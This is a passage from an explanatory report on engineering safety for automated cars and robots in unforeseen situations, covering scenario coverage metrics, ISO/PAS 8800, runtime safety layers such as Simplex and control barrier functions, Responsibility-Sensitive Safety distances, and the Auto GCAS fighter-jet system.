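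*What's Really Different with AI?* illustrates the method with a hypothetical case. An automated car drives along a straight city street beside a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to brake in time. The designers had included pedestrians and parked vehicles in the domain but had not specified that hidden areas might contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.

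Once engineers find this gap, they can decide before deployment how the car should respond. They add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to allow for people it cannot see. The published case gives no speeds, but a limit can be calculated from the figures used earlier for the fallen load (a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s²). If a pedestrian could appear 10 m ahead, the car must travel no faster than about 9.3 m/s (33 km/h) to stop in time, and it can obey this limit without knowing whether anyone is there.

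### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI components

If a trained neural network handles perception, the gap in the specification can become a gap in the training data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles and defines an AI model as something that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". As *What's Really Different with AI?* points out, this definition covers trained networks and older expert systems that reason from a store of knowledge, but not software that only follows fixed rules.

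For the street with parked cars, ISO/PAS 8800 would lead engineers to require training data with labelled examples of hidden areas. It also sets out how to manage an AI component throughout its life, including monitoring its performance after release. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) adds that the document requires developers to test AI models on artificially generated rare cases but leaves the method open.

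ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole car, and it gives little guidance on connecting that analysis to the network. Suppose the car must avoid hitting pedestrians and the network misses a pedestrian in one camera image out of a hundred. Scattered misses may barely affect how the car drives, but consecutive misses while somebody is crossing could be fatal. The miss rate is 1% in both cases, so engineers still have to work out which measure of the network's performance matters for the car's safety.

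### Finding scenarios and measuring coverage

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 5 to 50 m. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, so engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

Scenarios come from experts or from recorded traffic, and *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) describes the weaknesses of both sources. Experts can work through a structured description of the road efficiently, but their scenarios may not resemble real traffic. Recorded scenarios are realistic but include only what happened during recording.

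Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios that the collection contains. In an example from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 classes of scenario, so a database with only one of these classes has 12.5% coverage. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with no second lane.

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tried several coverage measures on drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in in front". They also used 18 tags for details such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, so coverage was complete by this measure.

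De Gelder and colleagues then checked how much of the driving time their scenarios accounted for. About 25% fell into none of the ten categories. The explanation was harmless, because adding the category "no leading vehicle" closed the gap, but the tags alone would not have revealed it. They also warn that a vague enough category can hide a gap. For example, the categories "driving on a motorway" and "driving on any other road" together cover all driving time, but engineers learn almost nothing from them.

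Roßberg and colleagues let a neural network form the categories instead. They used three-second scenes from the same motorway recordings, each containing the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The network sorted similar scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then asked how many scenes a collection needs for engineers to be 95% confident that it includes every category occurring at least once in 1,000 scenes.

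A category that appears in 0.1% of scenes has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of being absent from *n* independent scenes, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 scenes. More scenes are needed if all the other categories must appear too, because some of those are also rare. In simulations, Roßberg and colleagues needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. By this test, their training set of 9,841 scenes would be large enough for 64 categories but much too small for 128.

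They call the figures approximate because they ran fewer simulations than full precision would require. They also chose the scenes so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which means the frequencies do not match ordinary traffic. The dependence on the number of categories is more informative than the exact figures. Coarse categories make a collection look complete sooner but may group together scenes that need different responses.

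### Scenarios written by language models

Language models could help find dangerous scenarios that neither experts nor recordings supply. Hodge and colleagues mention systems that turn crash reports or written descriptions of a domain into simulated traffic. Their own system tests a simulated robot that must visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned this task in about 15 million randomly generated practice scenarios.

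One language model proposes layouts of tiles and obstacles, and a second criticises them. The robot then attempts each revised layout in simulation. If the robot often fails or collides, or misses many tiles, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, it must write a layout that differs from its recent ones. Both models run on a laptop, so a company can keep its safety data private.

Hodge and colleagues compared this system with two random generators, one using 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each method produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted every layout 50 times. The robot completed fewer runs and had more collisions on the layouts from the language models than on the random ones. One of the worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, where the robot collided 144 times in 50 attempts. The written descriptions of the layouts helped the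 researchers recognise this cluster as a triggering condition.

Coverage was worse than with random generation. The language models kept arranging obstacles in patterns such as circles and blocking lines, and they usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. Some of the extra failures may have come from crowded rooms. A comparison with a random generator that always used the maximum numbers would have shown how much the layout contributed. The researchers recommend random generation for breadth and language models for difficult cases.

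The experiment tests only part of the problem of unexpected situations. The language models could combine tiles and obstacles in ways nobody had tried, but the file format could not represent anything else, such as a spilled liquid on the floor. Hodge and colleagues say the format could be extended to weather and moving objects, but somebody would have to think of each addition.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

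Developers can estimate how often something new will turn up even though they cannot say what it will be. Suppose that a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters and sorted them into kinds. Some kinds occurred thousands of times, but 40 occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind as

P(new) ≈ f₁/n = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the total number of encounters. On average, about one of the next 250 encounters would be of a new kind. According to *STADS* (2018), the rule goes back to Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War.

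This works because each of the 10,000 recorded encounters can be compared with the other 9,999. An encounter would have been new relative to the others only if its kind occurred once in the record, which is true of 40 encounters. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its chance of being new should be about 40 in 10,000.

Software testers already use the rule. *STADS* treats testing as a search for new species, in which a program generates random inputs and each new type of behaviour counts as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, the estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose one. The bound holds because the first error would be a new species, but most new species need not be errors, so most of the 0.4% might be odd events that the car would handle well.

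The rule assumes that encounters are independent. If ten cars in the fleet pass the same fallen load, the record contains ten encounters with that kind of object, although the fleet has met only one fallen load. The kind no longer counts among those seen once, so the estimate falls. Even an estimate of zero would not prove that the record includes every kind. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of being absent from a record of 10,000.

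The encounters must also come from the same unchanging distribution as future ones. Ten thousand encounters in a city in summer do not support an estimate for the same city in snow. If a new type of electric scooter goes on sale next year, the share of new encounters may jump, and developers could not have predicted this from last year's record. If developers notice a change, they can start a new count, but they must discard the earlier data. If they do not notice it, they will keep using a precise estimate that applies only to the earlier traffic.

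The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It is zero if the developers put every encounter into a single category, because no kind then occurs exactly once, and 100% if they record encounters in such detail that no two are alike. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a strong effect like this in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities into 78 kinds by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the share of recordings in kinds with few recordings rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of recordings belonged to kinds with fewer than five.

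Pal and colleagues calculated these shares directly from the recordings, so the shares leave out kinds that were never recorded. The 95% does not apply to roads, because the data come from people's movements and 275 hospital admissions, but a figure for roads would also depend on the choice of categories. The most useful categories for a car would probably be those that require different responses, but choosing them means deciding in advance which differences matter.

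### How much of the problem comes from AI

Replacing neural networks with hand-written rules would not make the specification complete, as the example of the fallen load shows. *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by researchers and engineers from the car, rail and chip industries, makes this argument in more detail. The safety researcher Philip Koopman had remarked that machine learning "breaks the Vee", a common diagram of the engineering process in which each level of requirements on one side has matching tests on the other. The paper replies that the open context breaks this process as well.

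Proponents of this view accept that some problems are specific to AI. Engineers cannot read the reasons for a decision from a network's parameters, which may number in the billions, and a slight change in an image can produce a very different output. Engineers also have to show that the training data are adequate. The hidden pedestrian case, however, arose because nobody had specified that hidden areas matter.

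The argument partly supports settling decisions in advance, because engineers can analyse the street, the hidden areas and the required speed before they choose any technology, and the results apply to every design. However, the paper does not measure how many accidents come from AI and how many from the open context, and its only detailed case is hypothetical. The two sources also interact, since a network's ability to cope with something new depends partly on what its developers knew to include in the training data.

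### What the designers' categories leave out

The main objection is that developers describe the domain in their own categories and then measure completeness against the same description. Roßberg and colleagues criticise tag-based methods for this, because such methods cannot reveal a scenario that no tag describes. Their own method avoids tags, but its scenes consist only of vehicles' positions and speeds. Such data would show no sign of a mattress on the road unless the vehicles swerved round it. A collection of scenes could therefore pass the completeness test with no information about fallen loads.

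The car may also leave the domain without detecting it. Suppose its designers exclude heavy rain to keep it out of deep water. On a sunny day, a water main bursts and floods an underpass. Every condition the car checks is still within limits, but it is driving into the deep water that the rain limit was meant to avoid. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a car must cope with the conditions it meets, even if they differ from those it was designed for, and they leave measuring this difference to future research.

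There may also be too many rare scenarios to find. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is hazardous. If every hazardous encounter has the same cause, engineers will soon find it and can remove the whole risk. If there are 1,000 different causes, each occurring once in ten million encounters, correcting one removes only a thousandth of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when hazards are distributed this way, finding enough of the unknown ones before deployment may be too expensive.

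Defenders of the view reply that developers should keep monitoring their systems after deployment. Burton and McDermid propose that developers choose indicators of risk before release, set an expected value for each and compare it with what happens on the road. They also describe a proposed system in which a regulator investigates if accidents exceed a target. A problem confined to one manufacturer would point to a fault in its cars, while a problem in all makes would suggest that the rules need revising. *What's Really Different with AI?* adds that a company should be prepared to take its whole fleet off the road in severe cases. Robotaxi recalls already allow companies to correct every car after one has failed.

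Monitoring helps only the cars that encounter a situation after somebody has understood it. The first car to encounter it can use only the responses it already has. It may not even report the event if its software records only the kinds of trouble its designers listed.

The first car has a better chance in a narrower domain. In SAE International's example of a vehicle confined to a military base and limited to 25 miles per hour, the vehicle could stop in about 13 m with the delay and braking used above. If its sensors detected an obstacle, stopping would probably be good enough, whether the obstacle was a crate, an escaped horse or an unfamiliar object. The designers would then have settled the decision without foreseeing the specific situation.

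On a motorway, the same response fails when a load lies 50 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. Burton and McDermid accept that some triggering conditions will inevitably remain unknown in such complex systems. They therefore want engineers to build machines that can also cope with events nobody foresaw, and they criticise ISO 21448 for not covering this ability.

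## The view that every action should stay inside a proven safe set

A machine can sometimes respond well to a surprise without understanding it. The slow vehicle on the military base, for example, could stop. Engineers who take this view leave most decisions to complex software, which may include neural networks. They add a small layer that overrides any command that could make a collision unavoidable, and they prove mathematically that this layer works.

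Supporters of this view concentrate on a small layer for several reasons. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) cite a list of 176 types of hazard for driverless cars and consider it impractical to build a separate detector and remedy for each. One layer can deal with many hazards if they could all lead to the same result, such as a collision. Sifakis and Harel also think that engineers cannot formally verify the overall behaviour of autonomous systems, whereas a small component may be simple enough to verify.

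The safety layer also lets engineers use a new kind of controller before anyone knows how to verify it, because they design the layer separately. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such layers, methods for verifying a new kind of controller usually arrive years or decades after the controller.

### Safe sets

A state consists of the quantities that matter for the machine's motion, such as a car's speed *v* and its distance *d* from an obstacle. A set S of states is safe if it contains no collisions and if, from every state in S, the machine has at least one action that keeps it in S. The layer permits only actions that keep the machine in S, so a machine that starts in S stays there and never collides. Mathematicians call such a set invariant. Rueß and Burton write the condition for automatic emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that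 braking from any state in S leads to a state in S.

For a stationary obstacle, with the delay of 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s² used for the fallen load, S contains the states in which

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/16

Once the car has started to respond, only the rest of the delay counts toward its stopping distance. At 30 m/s, the car must be at least 71 m from the obstacle. At 60 m it has not hit anything, but it is already outside S because it can no longer stop in time. A layer that intervened only after a collision, or even only once the gap was very small, would act too late.

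### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. In each cycle, perhaps every tenth of a second, it works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next cycle.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes to the brakes and steering.
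4. Otherwise, the backup takes control.

For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 120 m from a crate. The complex controller has misclassified the crate as an empty bag and proposes to keep going. The car covers 3 m per cycle, and the backup needs 71.25 m to stop it. The monitor lets the car continue until it is 72 m from the crate. Another cycle would bring it to 69 m, which is too close to stop in time, so the backup brakes and the car stops 0.75 m from the crate.

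The monitor does not need to recognise the crate, but it must detect that something is there. It must also ignore the complex controller's classification of the object as harmless. The drawback is that the car brakes just as hard for an empty bag.

The tutorial distinguishes explicit from implicit monitoring. With explicit monitoring, engineers work out S beforehand and the monitor checks whether the predicted state is in S, as in the crate example. With implicit monitoring, the machine simulates the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and checks that it would end safely. Implicit monitoring takes more computing during operation, but engineers do not have to describe all of S in advance.

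Sifakis and Harel describe a similar arrangement in which the main system regains control once the monitor finds that it has recovered. They warn that the monitor must detect a problem early enough for the backup to help, which requires a good understanding of how the machine moves. Both the monitor and the backup must be based on an explicit model that engineers have validated. If engineers can state the essential safety properties in a suitable formal logic, existing tools can generate the monitor automatically.

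### Control barrier functions

A Simplex layer does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully. An alternative is to correct the complex controller's commands gradually, by as little as safety requires. The tutorial calls this an active set invariance filter. Such a filter can use a control barrier function *h*, a number that is positive inside S, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter permits only commands for which

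dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.5 per second, *h* may fall by at most 30 per second when it is 60 and at most 3 per second when it is 6. This limit shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero, so *h* cannot become negative.

For a car approaching a stationary object, and ignoring the delay, engineers can take *h* as the distance left over after full braking at *b* = 8 m/s²:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car's acceleration is *a*, then dh/dt = −v − va/b. Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

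a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 30 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the object | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 116 m | 60 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 86 m | 30 m | −4 m/s² |
| 56 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

If the complex controller commands a steady speed of 30 m/s at 86 m, the filter substitutes braking at 4 m/s², but it would not change a command to brake at 5 m/s². As long as *h* is not negative, the filter never requires more braking than the car can deliver. When a machine can both steer and brake, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted command closest to the controller's.

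### Reachability analysis

Both methods need a safe set, and for many machines no simple formula describes one. Reachability analysis computes every state a machine could reach under any disturbance within stated limits. For example, if a car travelling at 30 m/s starts braking after half a second and slows at somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s², it will stop after 71 to 90 m, so it is safe only if the next 90 m are clear.

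Engineers can also work backwards from the states that count as collisions to find every state from which some disturbance could force a collision whatever the machine does. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

The drawback is the amount of computation. If engineers divide each quantity into 100 steps, two quantities give 10,000 states but six give a trillion. They can use coarser, more cautious approximations, but these make the safe set smaller than it needs to be. Some machines repeat a limited calculation while they operate. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a 2024 workshop, describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables in unpredictable currents. Its developers used online reachability analysis to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings.

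### A safe distance behind another car

On a road, the safe set also depends on what other drivers do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving automation company, proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules were meant to express a driver's legal duty of care mathematically, and they include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is limited.

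Their formula for following another car assumes the worst behaviour that the rules allow. The car ahead, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind, travelling at v_r, may have been speeding up when the danger arose, so the formula assumes that it accelerates at a_acc throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min.

During the response time, the rear car covers

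v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ²

It is then travelling at v_r + ρ·a_acc, so braking takes another

(v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2b_min)

Meanwhile, the front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The minimum safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car slows more quickly, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

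In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 s and may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, reaching 31.5 m/s. The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car can reliably brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road, or 2 m/s² on a slippery one.

| | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response | 15.38 m | 15.38 m |
| Braking distance from 31.5 m/s | 124.03 m | 248.06 m |
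| Minus braking distance of the car ahead | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum safe distance | about 83 m | about 207 m |

The proof is correct in both columns. If the road is slippery but the car still assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², it will keep a gap of 83 m and, in the worst case, hit the stationary car ahead at about 22 m/s (80 km/h). The decision to keep that gap is valid but unsound, because the braking assumption is false.

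The second column assumes that only the rear car has poor grip. If the car ahead can also brake at only 2 m/s², the formula gives about 38 m, less than the distance on the dry road. A car that detects ice under its own wheels should not rely on this shorter distance, because the car ahead may have winter tyres or be on a dry patch.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also specify what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short. It may keep accelerating up to the assumed limit during its response time, but then it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the gap is too short. Every dangerous period therefore begins from a gap that was just long enough, so the formula guarantees that the rear car will not hit the car ahead during that period. The same argument applies to each dangerous period, so the guarantee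 covers the whole journey.

When several cars are nearby, the automated car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules never require it to speed up. If they required a car to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The published proof was written for human readers, but computers can also check such proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the RSS rules for following another car in KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proves that the model contains no collisions. It then translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derives monitors that measure how well a simulated car agrees with the model. This guards against mistakes in the mathematics and the translation,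 but not against an incorrect figure for braking performance.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS, the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, is a rare example of an overriding layer with a long service record. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. According to the company's page *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

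The structure resembles Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The software has to calculate how much height a recovery takes, but it does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. For example, an aircraft diving at 45° and 250 m/s loses roughly 450 m during a 5 g pull-up, plus about 180 m if it first takes a second to roll level. Any state with less height above the terrain than the recovery takes is outside the safe set.

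The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.2%. But test pilots chose the manoeuvres, so this figure is only a rough guide to performance in service.

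The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an AFRL news article counts 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest saved in July 2020. These counts may all be out of date, so the present total may be higher. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a confirmed case in which the software recovered an upside-down F-22, completing the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. The US Navy is also adopting the system for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

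AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. AFRL helped develop the system, so the estimate is not independent, but the confirmed rescues are strong evidence that a simple layer can save people even when it has no model of the situation.

However, the conditions are unusually favourable. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and the sky above a diving aircraft is nearly always free. A car shares the road with objects that no map contains, it has no escape route as dependable as the sky, and a sudden stop may itself cause a crash.

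### Monitors on robots

Newer work applies similar checks to robots, although many of the monitors only report violations. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot for removing space debris, which must choose where to grip an object, grip it and pull it closer without a collision. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for an existing version of this robot, covering, for example, where it makes contact and how much force it applies. They checked the design with a proof tool and built monitors to check requirements while the robot ran.

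The researchers then introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. Tests on physical hardware, however, showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fit the limitations of the real equipment. A monitor can enforce a requirement perfectly and still give poor protection if the requirement was written for a better gripper than the robot has.

The same report also describes a simulated warehouse where a robot hanging from an overhead frame works near a person. The monitor checks that the two stay far enough apart, using limits from standards for robots that share a workspace with people. A warning that the person is already too close may help investigators but come too late to protect the person. Neither monitor provides a safe set unless the robot also has a verified response it can still carry out when the alarm comes.

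### When the road is more slippery than assumed

Rueß and Burton list uncertainty about the safe set among the problems of open contexts. Friction is the clearest example. A car could always assume it can brake at only 2 m/s², but it would then have to stay 207 m behind the car ahead, even on a dry road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different bounds for wet roads, ice and snow. Adapting the bounds to conditions avoids much of the excess caution that comes from always assuming the worst. Better information about the car's own brakes can also shorten the required gap. If the car can reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the minimum gap falls from 83 m to about 42 m.

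Adaptation takes time, however. Suppose the car is 83 m behind another when it runs onto ice and immediately realises that it can brake at only 2 m/s², so it now needs a gap of 207 m. If the car ahead keeps going at 30 m/s, the rear car must brake for about four seconds before the gap is safe for its new, lower speed. No proof covers the car during that time, which may be longer if the car is slow to notice the ice. To avoid this, the car would have to slow down while it is still on dry road.

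Defenders of the approach can reply that every method makes assumptions, and a proof at least makes them explicit. An engineer can read the figure of 4 m/s², test it and argue about it, which is much harder with an assumption implicit in a neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because those values determine what road users may expect of each other.

Regulation helps decide who is responsible, but it cannot make the assumed values true. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumes 8 m/s², it stops in about 11 m less. A car following at the minimum distance could then hit it at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) despite obeying the rule.

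### Objects the sensors miss

The layer can keep the car away only from objects the sensors have detected. Sifakis and Harel recommend "relative verification" for systems with AI components, in which engineers prove the conventional parts correct on the assumption that the AI parts are correct. Such a proof is useful, but it leaves open whether the car's perception is correct.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each system dangerously misses an object once in 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can check a rate of one failure in 30,000 hours with a manageable amount of recorded driving, but could never directly check a rate of one in a billion.

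The calculation depends heavily on independence. If 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also affects the other, both fail about once in three million hours, 300 times as often as if their misses were independent. An object that no designer thought of is a likely common cause, since the developers of both systems may have left it out of their tests. Using sensors that work on different physical principles, such as cameras and radar, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. At night, a black rubber mat might be hard to see on camera and also reflect radar poorly.

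### Margins that stop the traffic

Engineers could answer many of these doubts by widening the margins, but this soon makes the machine useless. At 30 m/s, with cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,960 cars an hour if they keep gaps of 50 m. That falls to about 1,220 with gaps of 83 m and to 510 with gaps of 207 m. On a busy road, other drivers would also keep moving into the longer gaps, and the automated car would drop back each time.

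Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If they assume the front car can brake harder, fewer real cars will exceed the assumed value, but the rear car must drive more defensively. At the extreme, it must treat every car ahead as if it were stationary. With the dry-road figures, this would require a gap of about 139 m, which they say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They prefer rules that let a driver rely on reasonable behaviour from others.

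Even modest margins do not guarantee progress. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four vehicles that reach a four-way stop together, each waiting for another to go first as the right-of-way rule requires. All four stay in a safe set forever without crossing. Engineers need a separate rule to break the deadlock, because a proof that nothing bad happens does not establish that the machine will complete its journey.

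### When no safe action is left

Sometimes every available action carries some danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. A rule forbidding such positions would keep the car off the road. They therefore promise only that a car following their rules should never cause a collision and should be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

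This is better at determining blame than at protecting the passengers. The car that meets the fallen load, for example, is already outside the safe set when it detects the load. Even ignoring the delay, the barrier condition would require braking at about 8.8 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s². A layer that can only brake would therefore brake fully and still hit the load. It might also block the complex controller from swerving into an empty lane.

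Engineers can add swerving to the backup, which enlarges the safe set to include states where the car can either stop or move into a free lane. The RSS rules support this, since one of them requires a driver to avoid an accident if this is possible without causing another. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites work on safe swerves and on uncertain perception. But each extra manoeuvre makes the layer larger and harder to verify, and swerving also requires information about the next lane. If a motorcycle is approaching fast in that lane, the layer must also identify what the load is.

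## The view that the machine must reason about what it has not met

A car cannot use a safe-distance formula to identify a fallen load, and no list of scenarios will describe everything that could fall off a lorry. Some researchers conclude that the machine needs general ways of working out what it is facing and what to do about it.

### Why lists and safety layers leave gaps

In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis argue that developers cannot make such machines trustworthy just by adding sensors, safety components and test cases. Their example is a robot that parks customers' cars, a much easier job than driving on public roads. Customers could still reasonably ask whether the robot would notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep underneath one, what it would do next, and how it would react to someone chasing it and shouting. Developers can add a test for each question, but customers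 will keep thinking of new ones.

A layer that prevents collisions would not help the child. The robot could stay inside its safe set, park the car perfectly and still leave the child locked in. To do better, it would have to recognize that the small figure on the back seat could be left alone for hours, and then change its plan.

People can often respond sensibly to events they have never experienced. *Expecting the Unexpected* opens with a television picture from Japan in 2011, in which drivers encounter a tsunami wave, turn round and drive away. Presumably few had practised for it. But human drivers have years of experience of the physical world. The gaps in lists and layers also do not prove that a machine could fill them by reasoning.

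### The five functions and the fallen load

Sifakis's five functions (perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation) divide the problem into parts. Perception has to turn camera and radar data into something like "stationary object, half a metre high, with a loose edge flapping in the wind". In Sifakis's design, it also reports each object's type, but the load may not belong to any type the designers listed. *Expecting the Unexpected* warns that a system that can store only objects of known types may misclassify such an object or discard it. The paper recommends recording properties separately from types, so that the car can use "half a metre high" and "flapping" even if it can't classify the object.

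Reflection combines this information into a model of the whole scene, including the lorry, the lanes and a motorcycle coming up fast in the next lane. It draws on a store of knowledge that designers fill beforehand and the system extends as it operates. A general entry such as "things that flap are light" would cover plastic bags and flattened boxes that nobody had listed. Sifakis requires that any change the system detects in its surroundings match a pattern in the store. The machine's ability to handle things its designers did not foresee therefore depends on how general the patterns are, but general patterns have exceptions, such as a heavy crate under a flapping tarpaulin.

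Goal management selects the goals that matter in the current situation. Sifakis separates critical goals, which are conditions the machine must never violate, from best-effort goals such as saving time or energy. Arriving on time is a best-effort goal, so the car can drop it at once. Avoiding the load and avoiding the motorcycle are both critical goals.

Planning searches for actions that avoid every bad state, whatever happens outside the machine's control, and that eventually reach a target state. Suppose the load is 50 m away, the car is travelling at 30 m/s, and the motorcycle is level with it at 40 m/s. If the car swerves immediately, it may hit the motorcycle. If it only brakes, it hits the load at 18 m/s.

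A planner might find a combination of braking and steering that works. After the usual delay of 0.5 s, the car brakes at 8 m/s² for another 0.5 s. It is then 21 m from the load and travelling at 26 m/s, and the motorcycle is 11 m ahead. The car can now move 2 m sideways before it reaches the load by accelerating sideways at about 6 m/s², which is hard but within the tyres' grip. No designer needs to have written "brake, let the motorcycle pass, then steer" as a rule. But the plan assumes that the motorcycle keeps its speed, so it could fail if the rider also brakes for the load.

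Self-adaptation supervises the other functions and can change their parameters or add and remove goals. It would hardly help with this load, but afterwards the car could stay further behind that lorry. If the object turned out to be a covered crate, the car could also treat flapping as weaker evidence that something is light.

These functions describe what the machine must do, but engineers still have to build parts that do it well. Sifakis wrote in 2018 that machine learning was essential for autonomy but could meet only a small part of what designing autonomous systems requires.

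### Design principles for unpredicted events

*Expecting the Unexpected* gives designers more practical advice, much of it about behaviour. They can write abstract rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", and separately define which sensor readings trigger the rule and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a motorway would reduce its speed, while a factory delivery vehicle could stop at once. One rule can cover many events, but designers must still translate "cannot understand" into sensor readings, which may be the hardest part.

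A machine can also investigate. If a large unknown object blocks a factory vehicle's route, the vehicle can compare its camera images with pictures on the internet and gently push the object. It may find that the object is an empty box. To investigate this way, the vehicle may need an arm or extra sensors that it does not need for deliveries.

A car travelling at 30 m/s cannot prod a load, but it can benefit from another of the paper's principles, looking further ahead. If a higher camera let the car detect the load at 75 m instead of 50 m, the car could stop in time without knowing what the load was.

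The paper also argues that machines should monitor themselves. At a 2015 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a robot from MIT apparently tried to step out of a vehicle that was still moving, began to shake and fell. If it had sensed the motion or the shaking, it might have avoided the fall.

Another principle is that all of the machine's software should have access to its sensors and motors, so that it can use them for purposes nobody planned. The machine should also have everyday knowledge of the world, such as that boxes on a floor do not start moving by themselves but people do. A vehicle with this knowledge can leave more room beside a person than beside a box, even in a building it has never entered.

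The remaining principles concern how the machine deals with others. If a car's lane is empty while vehicles queue in the next one, the car should probably join the queue, because its lane may be blocked further on. Copying other vehicles will sometimes be a mistake, for instance if the queue leads only to an exit. Vehicles can also announce what they intend to do, negotiate with other road users and ask people for help.

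The list is useful as a checklist, but little evidence supports it. The researchers compiled it from discussions with scientists and professionals and reviewed it after a student workshop. They did not test whether machines built this way handle unexpected situations better.

### Models that join vision, language and action

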